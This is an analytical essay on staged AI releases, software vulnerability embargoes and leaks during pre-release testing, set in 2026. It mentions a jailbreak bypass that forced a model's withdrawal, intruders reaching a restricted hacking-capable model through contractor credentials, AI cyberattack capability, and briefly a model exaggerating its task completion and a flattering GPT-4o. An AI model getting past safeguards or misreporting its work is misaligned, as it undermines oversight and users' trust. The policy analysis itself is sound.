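On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview through its Project Glasswing program. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company worried the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

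The partners used the model to search their own code for weaknesses. In less than two months they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many partners also had the model write fixes and check new code before release.

That count includes every flaw found, whether or not it has been repaired. Anthropic concluded that verifying, disclosing and patching so many flaws was now the bottleneck in security, and said it would gradually shift its support towards that work. At the start it had committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for a model to draft a repair, but the people who maintain the software still have to check it. They may not have long to do so. Axios reports that Anthropic found in testing that Mythos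 needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a publicly known flaw in Windows.

The first stage also showed Anthropic which organisations it had left out. On June 2 it announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would get access once they met its security requirements. They included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors the first group had barely covered. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the most advanced tools for defence, and it expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Even a longer program of this kind could not have protected everyone in that time.

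The next step was a version for the general public, which Anthropic had said from the start would depend on building sufficient safeguards. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards that were robust enough, and a week later it released Claude Fable 5.

A fairly innocent explanation is that the safeguards may have been almost ready when Anthropic published the June 2 announcement, since it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them in the month before the launch. But Anthropic had not told the public what test the safeguards would have to pass, so readers knew it had set a condition but had to trust the company that the condition had been met.

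Project Glasswing could provide little evidence about those safeguards anyway, because its partners were given the model to find software flaws, the kind of work that Fable 5's filters block. Limited access lasted nine weeks, but a reported bypass led to Fable 5's withdrawal after only three days of general access.

Fable 5 was also a staged release, this time by function, since its filters passed risky requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Axios that the company expected these strict filters to block fewer harmless requests as testing continued. Starting strict makes sense because users will complain if a filter blocks too much, and the company can then loosen it, whereas the first people to discover that a filter is too loose may not report it.

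### GPT-5.6: thirteen days with a small group

In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners at first. A source told Axios that the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026).

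Before the preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol, OpenAI had used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an NVIDIA A100 chip for automated attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the preview would also test whether legitimate users could still get their work done. The safeguards sometimes paused an answer for review or blocked a harmless request, particularly in computer security, where attack and defence can look alike at first. A small group of companies is well suited to testing this, because programmers will notice if their work keeps being interrupted and have good reason to complain.

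During the preview, CAISI examined the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the government but didn't describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*).

Those changes suggest that something learned in June affected the product. It is much less clear whether any result could have stopped the second stage. Altman had told staff beforehand that he hoped for a wide release a "couple of weeks later", and it came after 13 days. That timing is consistent with either a largely settled date or tests that went well.

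The participants disagreed about who had made the decision. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, while a White House official replied that no permission was "required or granted". Neither side published a standard for the model to meet. A hospital deciding whether to use GPT-5.6 could therefore learn that the government had looked at the model, but not what the government was satisfied about.

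### Kimi K3.1 Pro: twelve days before the weights

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on October 23, 2026. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company promised to release the full weights by November 4, and it published them on Hugging Face that day, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported.

This stage depended on a date, and Moonshot's launch announcement attached no safety condition to the promise, though the company could still have changed its mind after a bad surprise. It had done much the same with the previous model, Kimi K3, when Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* page showed a countdown to the release of the weights on July 27.

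Moonshot made its main known safety decision before the hosted stage began, when it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how the company's models did on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the older K3 solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed only a small part of the improvement over K3. But unlike a filter on a hosted service, the cuts remain in effect after somebody downloads the model, at least until that person retrains it.

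During twelve days of hosted use, Moonshot could find ordinary faults, such as a tendency to damage files, and correct them before publishing the weights. But the period was a poor test of misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack could see from the announcement that in less than two weeks they would be able to run the model without an account or monitoring, so they had good reason to wait. Any misuse Moonshot saw would have come mostly from impatient or careless people.

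A hosted stage would be more informative if the developer didn't announce the date of the next stage. It could instead say it will publish the weights after a certain amount of use without a serious incident, and after outsiders have tried to retrain the model for harmful purposes. Companies that want to build on the weights would dislike the uncertainty, but nobody, including them, could reverse a bad release.

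### What a small group can't show

Developers choose early users because they are skilled or trustworthy, or because they have something important to protect. These are good reasons, but the people chosen differ from the public. Security engineers at a bank are unlikely to ask a model for advice about a marriage or confide in it every night. If OpenAI had first offered its flattering version of GPT-4o only to such people, they might have found the flattery irritating, but their use probably wouldn't have shown what it could do to someone with delusions.

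Early users may also like the model more than others will. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) reported that many of the most enthusiastic early reviews of GPT-5.6 came from OpenAI's own employees, and that there was little independent review. People who want to be in the next preview also have a reason to soften their criticism of this one.

A small preview can miss rare harms even if its users are well chosen. With 1,000 users, it will probably miss a fault that harms one user in 10,000, just as a small drug trial can miss a rare side effect.

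A preview among companies can reveal less than its number of users suggests. Suppose a fault appears only when a company has connected the model to its other software in a particular way. Then either everyone at a company is exposed to the fault or nobody is, so a preview at 20 companies is a sample of 20, however many people work there. If none of the 20 has the fault, it could still affect up to about 14% of all companies, at the usual 95% confidence level.

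A preview excludes attackers by design, so a company that vets its first users and sees no misuse learns something about its vetting but very little about its safeguards. Hired testers can imitate attackers, and OpenAI had outside experts doing this throughout the GPT-5.6 preview, but testers work for a limited time and are unlikely to think of everything. A criminal may also need months to work out how to use a new model in an existing fraud, and the developer may have widened access twice by then.

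A developer can therefore reasonably widen access in several steps, from dozens of organisations to thousands and then to everyone, and watch for different problems at each step. The first users can report whether the model does its job and whether the filters obstruct them. Rare faults and determined attacks will mostly appear later, so the developer needs to keep monitoring the model and be able to withdraw it after the last stage. If it releases the weights publicly, it loses much of its ability to monitor the model and nearly all of its ability to withdraw it.

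### Who gets access first, and who chooses?

Early access to a model is valuable. Project Glasswing's partners could repair their software before similar models became common, while organisations outside the program had to rely on older tools. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, although other banks face the same criminals. OpenAI reluctantly accepted a limited preview for GPT-5.6, but objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, businesses and defenders who need them, and argued that it shouldn't become the long-term default.

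Early access also gives companies a commercial advantage. The head of MagicPath AI, a software company, wrote just before the public launch of GPT-5.6 that he had been testing the model for months. A competitor who got it on July 9 had months less to build a product around it. Developers can reduce this advantage by restricting what early users may do with a model, but a rule against using it for product development would be hard to enforce.

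If the developer chooses who gets access, it may favour large customers, friendly reviewers or companies it hopes to do business with. Solaiman points out that limiting access concentrates power by leaving the important decisions with the company that built the system. If the government chooses, the developer's commercial interests matter less, but officials can favour companies they like or punish those they don't. The Decoder reports that Altman told his staff the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "on a customer by customer basis". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Without published criteria, a company that didn't get access couldn't tell whether officials had rejected it, or why.

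The 2021 Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access. A board could include people the developer would not have considered, which might reveal more of the ways people use a model. It could also protect outside auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. But if the board needed a month to choose participants, that would be longer than the whole GPT-5.6 preview, so it would have to choose them before the model was ready.

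A simpler improvement would be to reserve some places for a lottery among applicants who pass a security check. A small water company would then have some chance of getting in without knowing anyone at the developer or in the government. The evidence would also improve, because the group would include some users who weren't picked for their expertise or goodwill.

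## What do software security embargoes show about telling some people first?

A staged release gives a few people a product early. People who find software flaws have long faced a similar choice about whom to tell first. Users need to know about a flaw to protect themselves, but attackers can use the same details to get in.

Security researchers call the usual compromise coordinated disclosure. It goes roughly like this:

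1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or open-source project that maintains the software.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix, or patch.
3. If other companies need to prepare too, the vendor tells them under an embargo, an agreement to keep the information within a named group until a set date.
4. The vendor releases the patch, and the finder publishes the details then or a few weeks later.
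5. Users install the patch.

If the finder publishes a flaw before there is a patch, attackers can use it against people who have no fix. Waiting is also dangerous, because an attacker may have found the same flaw independently, and users who haven't heard of it can't switch off the affected feature or watch for break-ins. The vendor also has less reason to hurry if its customers don't know about the flaw. Even a well-timed patch can reveal the flaw to attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and attack everyone who hasn't updated yet.

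### What publication does to patches and attacks

Publishing a flaw makes vendors fix it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT, a centre that coordinates reports of flaws, and from the website SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. If a vendor otherwise had a 1% chance each day of releasing the patch, disclosure would cut the typical wait from about ten weeks to four.

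Attackers also respond to publication. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which therefore receive little traffic except attacks. The researchers recorded the traffic for nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, matched it to 328 randomly chosen flaws, and compared how attacks changed when a flaw's status changed.

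| What happened to the flaw | Change in daily attacks per computer | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody published it without a patch | +0.74 | 0.33 |
| The vendor patched it after it was public | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| The vendor patched it while it was secret, which revealed it | +0.25 | 0.20 |

The last result could easily be chance. The direction of the first result is more believable than its size, because the estimated sizes depend on the method. A regression in the same paper put the effect of publication at only 0.11 attacks a day. Only 44 of the flaws drew any attacks, and honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

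On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, but only 16 days after publication if a patch came out at the same time, apparently because the patch helped attackers write their tools. Attackers also exploited some flaws that were still secret. The honeypots recorded these attacks about 250 days before publication on average.

The researchers' model explains why a patch can both help and hurt. Suppose a share n of computers has the flaw, and users have patched a share θ of those. A random attack then succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). If each success is worth ρ to the attacker, each attempt costs c, and the attacker can make k attempts, developing the attack pays when

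k(ρn(1 − θ) − c) > C,

where C is the cost of writing the attack code. A patch lowers C immediately, while θ rises only as quickly as people install it. So attackers gain at first and lose later, and how much they gain depends on how slow users are.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared full public disclosure of flaws with more limited disclosure. Full disclosure didn't change the total volume of attacks, but it made them start earlier and spread across more targets. Earlier attacks are worse for users because they have had less time to update.

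Vendors need a limited period of protected time. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* treats the length of the secret period as a choice a public body can make to influence vendors. According to the 2006 honeypot paper, an earlier version of that work found that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was optimal.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has put this into practice with a fixed deadline. For over a decade before that, its researchers had let vendors choose when to publish. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019).

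Under the policy in force from 2021, Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If a vendor met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, so that users could update first. If not, Project Zero published at the deadline, although a vendor that promised a patch within another 14 days could get an extension.

Between February 2015 and July 2025, this is what happened to the 1,927 flaws that Project Zero counted:

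- vendors fixed 1,629 (about 85%) within 90 days
- they fixed another 238 during the 14-day extension
- Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch

Project Zero reports that vendors fixed 96.9% of vulnerabilities under deadline, counting those fixed during extensions. That record is impressive, but it has no comparison group. The team also reports that one vendor responded 40% faster over seven years, though some of that improvement might have happened anyway. Still, the record fits the finding that publication speeds up patches, and here the prospect of publication was usually enough to get a fix.

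The deadline can delay fixes for flaws reported without one. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over others that may be more serious.

It also argued that publishing an unfixed flaw did little for attackers, because a typical report covered only one link in a chain of flaws, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest could usually have found another way in. In the formula above, C stayed high even after publication.

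In July 2025 Project Zero added an earlier announcement, to be made within about a week of reporting a flaw. It would name the vendor and product and give the report date and the deadline (Willis, 2025). It would leave out technical details, and Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". He was worried about a delay that outsiders rarely saw. A chip maker might fix its driver while phone makers who used the driver didn't know there was a fix to include in their own updates. An early notice would prompt them to ask.

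Anyone can also use the public log to check who is late. On November 3, 2026, Project Zero listed six reports from that year whose deadlines had passed without a fix. Five concerned Android or Pixel, which are Google's own products.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The best-known exception to the 90-day rule was the 216-day embargo on Spectre and Meltdown. These design flaws in nearly all modern processors could let a program read passwords and other secrets it shouldn't have access to. Companies couldn't replace all those chips, so they had to change operating systems and cloud services to work around the flaws.

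| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 1, 2017 | Jann Horn of Project Zero tells the chip companies Intel, AMD and ARM about Spectre |
| August 7 | Project Zero extends its deadline |
| November 29 | Intel tells computer makers, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| January 3, 2018 | Google publishes the details; Intel tells US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team |
| January 9 | The date the companies had planned for publication |

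The first, second, third and last dates come from an Intel document and other records that SearchSecurity described. It was unclear why Intel waited almost six months to tell the computer makers.

Outsiders worked out that something was wrong before the embargo ended. The biggest clue, according to Willison (2018), was the patches that Linux developers were writing in public. One observer said that a change to how Linux handles memory looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline". Nobody had to break a promise, because the work on the fix was visible and the hurry made it look important.

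Press interest then grew, and Google published six days early. According to an engineer quoted by All About Circuits, many people were still testing their patches because they thought they had until January 9. An embargo that ends early can leave its members less prepared than a shorter one that ends on time, because they plan their work around the agreed date.

The choice of whom to warn caused more trouble than the leak. The companies warned early included Microsoft, Amazon, Lenovo and Alibaba, according to Digital Trends. The American government was not warned early. The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018) notes that this raised the possibility that the Chinese government learned of the flaws first, though that is speculation about what two Chinese companies might have passed on. Smaller cloud companies also had to wait while their larger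 competitors prepared.

Intel defended itself in a letter to Congress, saying there was no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws (MacRumors, 2018). It had not analysed whether they could affect critical infrastructure, because it didn't think industrial control systems were at risk. It had planned to brief the government before January 9, but news of the flaws leaked before it did.

The flaws stayed nearly secret for seven months even though so many companies knew about them. That counts in favour of embargoes, and the delay gave the largest cloud providers time to protect their customers. But Intel mainly told those who could help with the fix. A government agency couldn't have patched the processors, but it could have warned hospitals and power companies to prepare, or questioned Intel's view that industrial systems were safe.

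Project Zero generally declines to share its reports with third parties and asks vendors not to share them unnecessarily. It says embargo groups have led to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who can join.

### The Linux distributors' two weeks

Most users get Linux from distributors, which are companies and volunteer projects that package it with other software. Distributors share news of unpublished flaws on a private mailing list. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days, with less than seven preferred. When the embargo ends, the person who reported the flaw must immediately disclose it on a public list.

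The distributors can manage with so little time because much of the work comes before the embargo. Someone who finds a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, must first go to the kernel's security team and wait for a fix. The embargo then covers only the time that distributors need to package and test it. With Spectre, the embargo also had to cover the time needed to invent the fix.

The kernel team's occasional embargoes start when a fix is available, but a note in the kernel's documentation warns that the distributors' embargo period starts with the first message to their list. There was also a dispute over fixes that were already in the public code. One participant in the oss-security discussion pointed out that staying quiet about such a fix would leave most Linux users exposed to attackers who could infer the flaw from the code.

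### Reporting to the authorities within 24 hours

Since September 11, 2026, the EU has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report some flaws to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in its product, and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due within a month.

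Manufacturers report through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duty took effect more than a year before the Act's main product rules, which apply from December 2027.

Security experts objected to this duty while the EU was drafting the law, because it would give governments a collection of unpatched flaws. The first notice will often come before a patch exists, so the platform will hold a constantly updated set of serious flaws that attackers can still exploit. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, an unofficial guide, calls it a powerful defensive tool but "an extraordinary target" in the wrong hands. Hackers might break in, and intelligence agencies might be tempted to use a flaw for spying instead of helping to fix it.

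The most important safeguard is that the reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using. At least one attacker knows about each of these flaws, so a report reveals less than it would about a flaw known only to its finder. The other safeguard lets authorities delay passing a report on when sharing it would be too dangerous. A delay limits the number of copies but doesn't protect the first recipient's copy.

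The narrow trigger also limits what the authorities learn. By Intel's account, nobody was exploiting Spectre or Meltdown in 2017, so the 24-hour rule would not require Intel to tell anyone about a similar case today.

### How AI shortened the embargo in 2026

90-day deadlines made sense if attackers were unlikely to find the same flaw in that time. Better tools for finding flaws make long embargoes much less useful, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose attackers had a 10% chance of finding a flaw within 90 days. If AI made them ten times as likely to find it on any given day, that chance would rise to 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Cutting the embargo to 30 days would lower it to about 30%.

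Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, three days apart.

| | Old rule | Project Zero's new rule | Anthropic's new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From report to publication | 90 days | 90 days; 60 from February 2, 2027; 30 from January 3, 2028 | From January 1, 2027: 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
| Extra wait after a patch before full details | Project Zero 30 days, Anthropic 45 | None | 30 days |
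| Does severity matter? | Not for the 90 days | No | Yes |

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains Project Zero's change. Its researchers now find several flaws a week in products where they used to find a few a year. Attackers can also turn a patch into an attack so quickly that she treats the delay as zero, a model she calls reasonable though imperfect. The old 30-day wait after a patch therefore gave users a false sense of secrecy.

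The new rule delays publication for some flaws and brings it forward for others. Under the old rule, the details would normally come out on day 50 for a flaw fixed on day 20, and on day 120 for a flaw fixed on day 90. Now both come out on day 90. The new rule is simpler for Project Zero, which no longer has to agree with each vendor on whether a flaw counts as fixed.

Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate cut could expose users to attacks on unfixed flaws while the vendors were still improving their processes. They also feared that a strict deadline would lead them to fix less serious flaws first, or that vendors who couldn't meet it would stop trying. The cuts are gradual because of these objections.

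Anthropic says in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that it is seeing more cases of different parties finding the same flaw. It will still negotiate over flaws that nobody can fix in a month, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard. Anthropic also admits that it had not published some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days earlier, despite its own deadline, and says it is giving those maintainers 30 more days. A deadline is harder to enforce when AI finds flaws faster than volunteers can fix them, a bottleneck that Project Glasswing also ran into.

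Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether severity should affect how long vendors get to fix a flaw. Anthropic gives them less time for the worst flaws because those can do the most damage. Project Zero's Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm follows when attackers find a flaw, but not how likely they are to find it. Both are right about the facts, and severity matters for deciding what to fix first, because expected damage is the chance of discovery multiplied by the harm. However, Project Zero says it reports only flaws of substantial severity anyway, and a single deadline is easier to automate.

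The security company Mandiant measures the time between the release of a patch and the first known attack using the flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) collects its results: 63 days in 2018–19, 32 days in 2021–22, five days in 2023 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks typically began before the patch. Most of the fall came before 2024, when AI was much worse at finding flaws, so AI can't be the main cause. The figures also cover only flaws that attackers exploited. For 2026, *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) finds that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

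AI also weakens the idea that a bare announcement is harmless. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw knowing only roughly what it was about. Project Zero's early notices are vaguer than that. Still, in early November 2026 the log listed 44 open reports within their deadlines, including 33 to Apple that were mostly about image-handling software. An attacker with enough computing power could use that pattern to decide where to search for flaws.

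Fox (2026), writing for the Linux company Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, doesn't think the answer is to go faster. Fox argues that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process that relies on people and trust. Someone still has to check that a patch works and doesn't break a hospital's computers, which takes time whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### What applies to AI test results?

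A jailbreak of a hosted model is the AI finding most like a software flaw. The provider can add a filter, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in less than three weeks. The filter protects every user at once because nobody has to install anything. An embargo on the details can be short and has an obvious end. If the same trick works on other companies' models, those companies need to know, and the Spectre case suggests agreeing in advance on who they are.

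Embargoes are much harder to apply to a dangerous AI capability. If evaluators find that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer can filter its answers or hold it back. But there may be no patch that removes the ability, and other developers' next models may well have it, so it isn't clear what would end the embargo. If the model is good at hacking, defenders can use the time to repair their software, but only until a rival releases a similar model, on a date the defenders don't control. Preparing for biological weapons might take years.

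An embargo needs an end date, because without one the information can stay secret indefinitely. Project Zero let vendors set the date for over a decade, and many of them were slow. For a capability with no fix, overseers could tie the date to a decision instead. The public would get the test's conclusion before the model's release, or within a set number of days of the test if the model is not released. Prompts and methods that would help an attacker would stay confidential for as long as they are dangerous.

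Most safety evidence about AI wouldn't help an attacker much. A report of a software flaw is close to a set of instructions for exploiting it, but a finding that a model exaggerates how much of a task it has completed is of little use to a criminal, and the model's customers would like to know straight away. Developers may have commercial reasons to keep such a finding quiet until launch day, but they can't justify the delay on security grounds.

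Project Zero's deadline also works only because Project Zero can carry out its threat. If Microsoft misses the date, Google's researchers publish without Microsoft's permission. An evaluator whose contract lets the developer approve its report can't make that threat. The nearest equivalent in AI is the EU Code of Practice's usual limit of 30 business days on delaying independent evaluators' findings. But that limit applies to models already on the market, so the findings come too late to influence the decision to release them.

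## What leaks when overseers are told early?

An overseer who tests an AI model before its release may learn secrets such as software flaws, ways to get past the model's safeguards, what the developer plans to sell next, and whether the launch will hurt another company's share price. Leaks of these secrets harm different people, and some are much easier to repair than others.

| What leaks | Whom it harms | Can anyone repair the damage? |
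| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's weights | Anyone attacked with a copy; the developer, which loses control of its product | No |
| Access to a hosted model | The same people | The developer can cut off access once it notices |
| A way past the safeguards | People whom attackers target with the model's help | Usually, if the developer can block the technique |
| Unreleased abilities and plans | The developer, whose rivals can copy them or hurry | No, but the secret loses most of its value at launch |
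| Information that moves share prices | Investors who trade without it | Publication ends the advantage but doesn't refund anyone's losses |
| Private test questions | Everyone who relies on later results | Evaluators can write new questions, but then it is harder to compare old and new scores |

In their paper on evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues describe some less obvious ways secrets can leak. An evaluator who can retrain a model and study its filters learns what an attacker would most like to know. The probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can reveal details of its design. An evaluator who works for several developers may also carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators are unlikely to leak secrets and that companies can probably manage the risk.

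Test questions leak in the opposite direction, from the overseer to the developer. When an evaluator puts private questions to a hosted model, they pass through the developer's computers. If they end up in the training data for the next model, that model may remember the answers. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a 100-question test on its own but has memorized the answers to 30 of the questions. It will score about 58%. On a test of biological weapons knowledge, the inflated score could cause a false alarm. The error is worse on a test of honesty, where a model that has learned the expected answers could look safer than it is.

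### What the pound did before British statistics came out

It is hard to measure how often secrets leak, because successful leakers keep quiet. Leaks of economic statistics are an exception, because people who trade on a leaked figure move the price.

Until July 2017, British ministers, their advisers and other officials saw figures such as inflation 24 hours before the public, partly so that ministers could be briefed before they commented. The lists of recipients grew. The number of people with early access to gross domestic product (GDP) figures rose from 10 or 11 in 2006 to about 50 by 2015, and some figures went to more than 100 people. The Office for National Statistics ended the practice on July 1, 2017, and the Bank of England did the same three weeks later.

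Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022), in *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, used currency futures trades from 2012 to 2019 to compare how the pound moved against the dollar before and after this change. For each publication, they measured the surprise, meaning the published figure minus the median professional forecast, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. They checked whether the pound moved in the direction of the surprise during the 90 minutes before publication. If no trader knows more than the forecasters, the pound should be as likely to move in the opposite direction.

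Before July 2017, the pound began moving in the direction of the coming news before three of the four official figures that mattered to the market were published: inflation, retail sales and industrial production. The drift became clear about 30 minutes before publication and made up, on average, 42% of the total price move. For retail sales, a surprise of one standard deviation moved the pound by about 0.22%, of which about 0.10 percentage points came before publication. Two private surveys, of manufacturing and construction, also moved the pound, but officials never saw them early and the pound didn't drift before they were published.

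After early access ended, the drift shrank by about 94%, to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the reaction at the moment of publication grew by 32%. The news moved the pound about as much in total as before, but nearly all of the movement now came when everyone could see the figure.

This is strong evidence that early access led to leaks, although the study can't identify anyone who leaked. Some traders may have made better forecasts from public data or satellite images, but it is hard to see why they would have lost that ability in July 2017. The researchers also found that the Brexit referendum didn't explain the change. After July 2017, the pound reacted more to the official British figures but less to American ones.

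The estimate of 94% is less certain than the direction of the change. Only 30 monthly publications of each figure followed the new rule, so the researchers had to pool them. The private surveys are also an imperfect comparison because the pound had never drifted ahead of their release, so they can't show whether such drifts were disappearing for some other reason.

Kurov and colleagues note that fairly little early information can produce a large drift, so a single official who leaked might have been enough to cause the 42% drift. The figure does not measure the share of officials who leaked.

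### LLaMA and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. The leak most likely came from one of the researchers Meta had approved, who had no role in overseeing the company. Meta could not recall the copies. That July it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, so it evidently didn't regard wide circulation of such models as a disaster.

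Leaks about Claude Mythos Preview began before Anthropic announced the model, and the first resulted from the company's own mistake. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reported on March 26 that close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The system made files public unless somebody marked them private. Some of the files were drafts describing Anthropic's most capable model yet. After Fortune asked about them, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a model with much better hacking and programming skills.

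The next day, shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks fell 5%, and those in Okta and Zscaler fell 6%, according to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026). One day's prices are much weaker evidence than eight years of currency trades, and other news may have contributed. But if the leak did cause the fall, anyone who had known about the model a day earlier could have made money by betting against those companies. An evaluator who sees a hacking result weeks before launch may be able to profit from it, just as a British official could from seeing an inflation figure a day early.

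On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a small group from a private online forum reportedly got access to it. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). They guessed the model's location using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company.

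This leak came through a contractor working for Anthropic. It is the AI case most relevant to outside testing because the contractor did evaluation work, but there is no sign that the contractor could act on safety evidence as an overseer would. Anthropic said it had found no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems.

According to a person familiar with the group, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration as support, its members used the model regularly for two weeks but avoided hacking with it, partly to escape notice. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), security executive David Lindner says that if a random forum had got in, China must have done so already. He gave no evidence, but two weeks of undetected use suggests that a more careful intruder could have gone unnoticed. Unlike Meta, Anthropic could shut intruders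 out once it found them.

In June, the source was an overseer, Senator Mark Warner, who said at a hearing on June 11 that the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to the head of the National Security Agency. An official later told the Associated Press that a Mythos model had found weaknesses in classified systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026).

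Warner's remark made public a striking test result that no system card contained, but it didn't give anyone the model or a way to misuse it. If the remark harmed anyone, it harmed the US government, by revealing to hostile states that those systems had been easy to break into. Whether it was a leak or good oversight depends partly on whether the agencies had already fixed the flaws.

So these cases give little support to the idea that overseers are the main danger, but they include only leaks that somebody noticed. A private tip from an official to a trader or a rival developer would probably never have made the news, and before the currency study, Britain had no good measure of such tips either.

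### Should American agencies test first?

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. But the British institute had been able to test earlier models before launch, including Claude Fable 5.

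Anthropic offered its new Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations and did not give it to the institute. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Two days before Politico's story, Anthropic had also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that neither company answered when asked whether it was withholding its models from the institute.

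The administration then changed its mind and again allowed American developers to give the institute early access, according to an October 11 Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). By then, American organisations were already using Mythos 5.1, so the institute could no longer influence that first release.

If a model can break into classified systems within hours, the American government has good reason to want to repair them before anyone else, even an ally, gets the model. That justifies a short head start for the people doing the repairs, but not keeping a skilled tester away from the model until after its launch. American customers benefit too when the institute contradicts a developer's own tests, as it did over GPT-6 Astra four days after Politico's story.

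Evaluators also don't have time to test one after another. The US government's testing centre had one week with Claude Opus 4.6. If the British institute had waited for the US centre to finish, Anthropic would probably have had to postpone the launch or go ahead without the British results.

### What the protections cost

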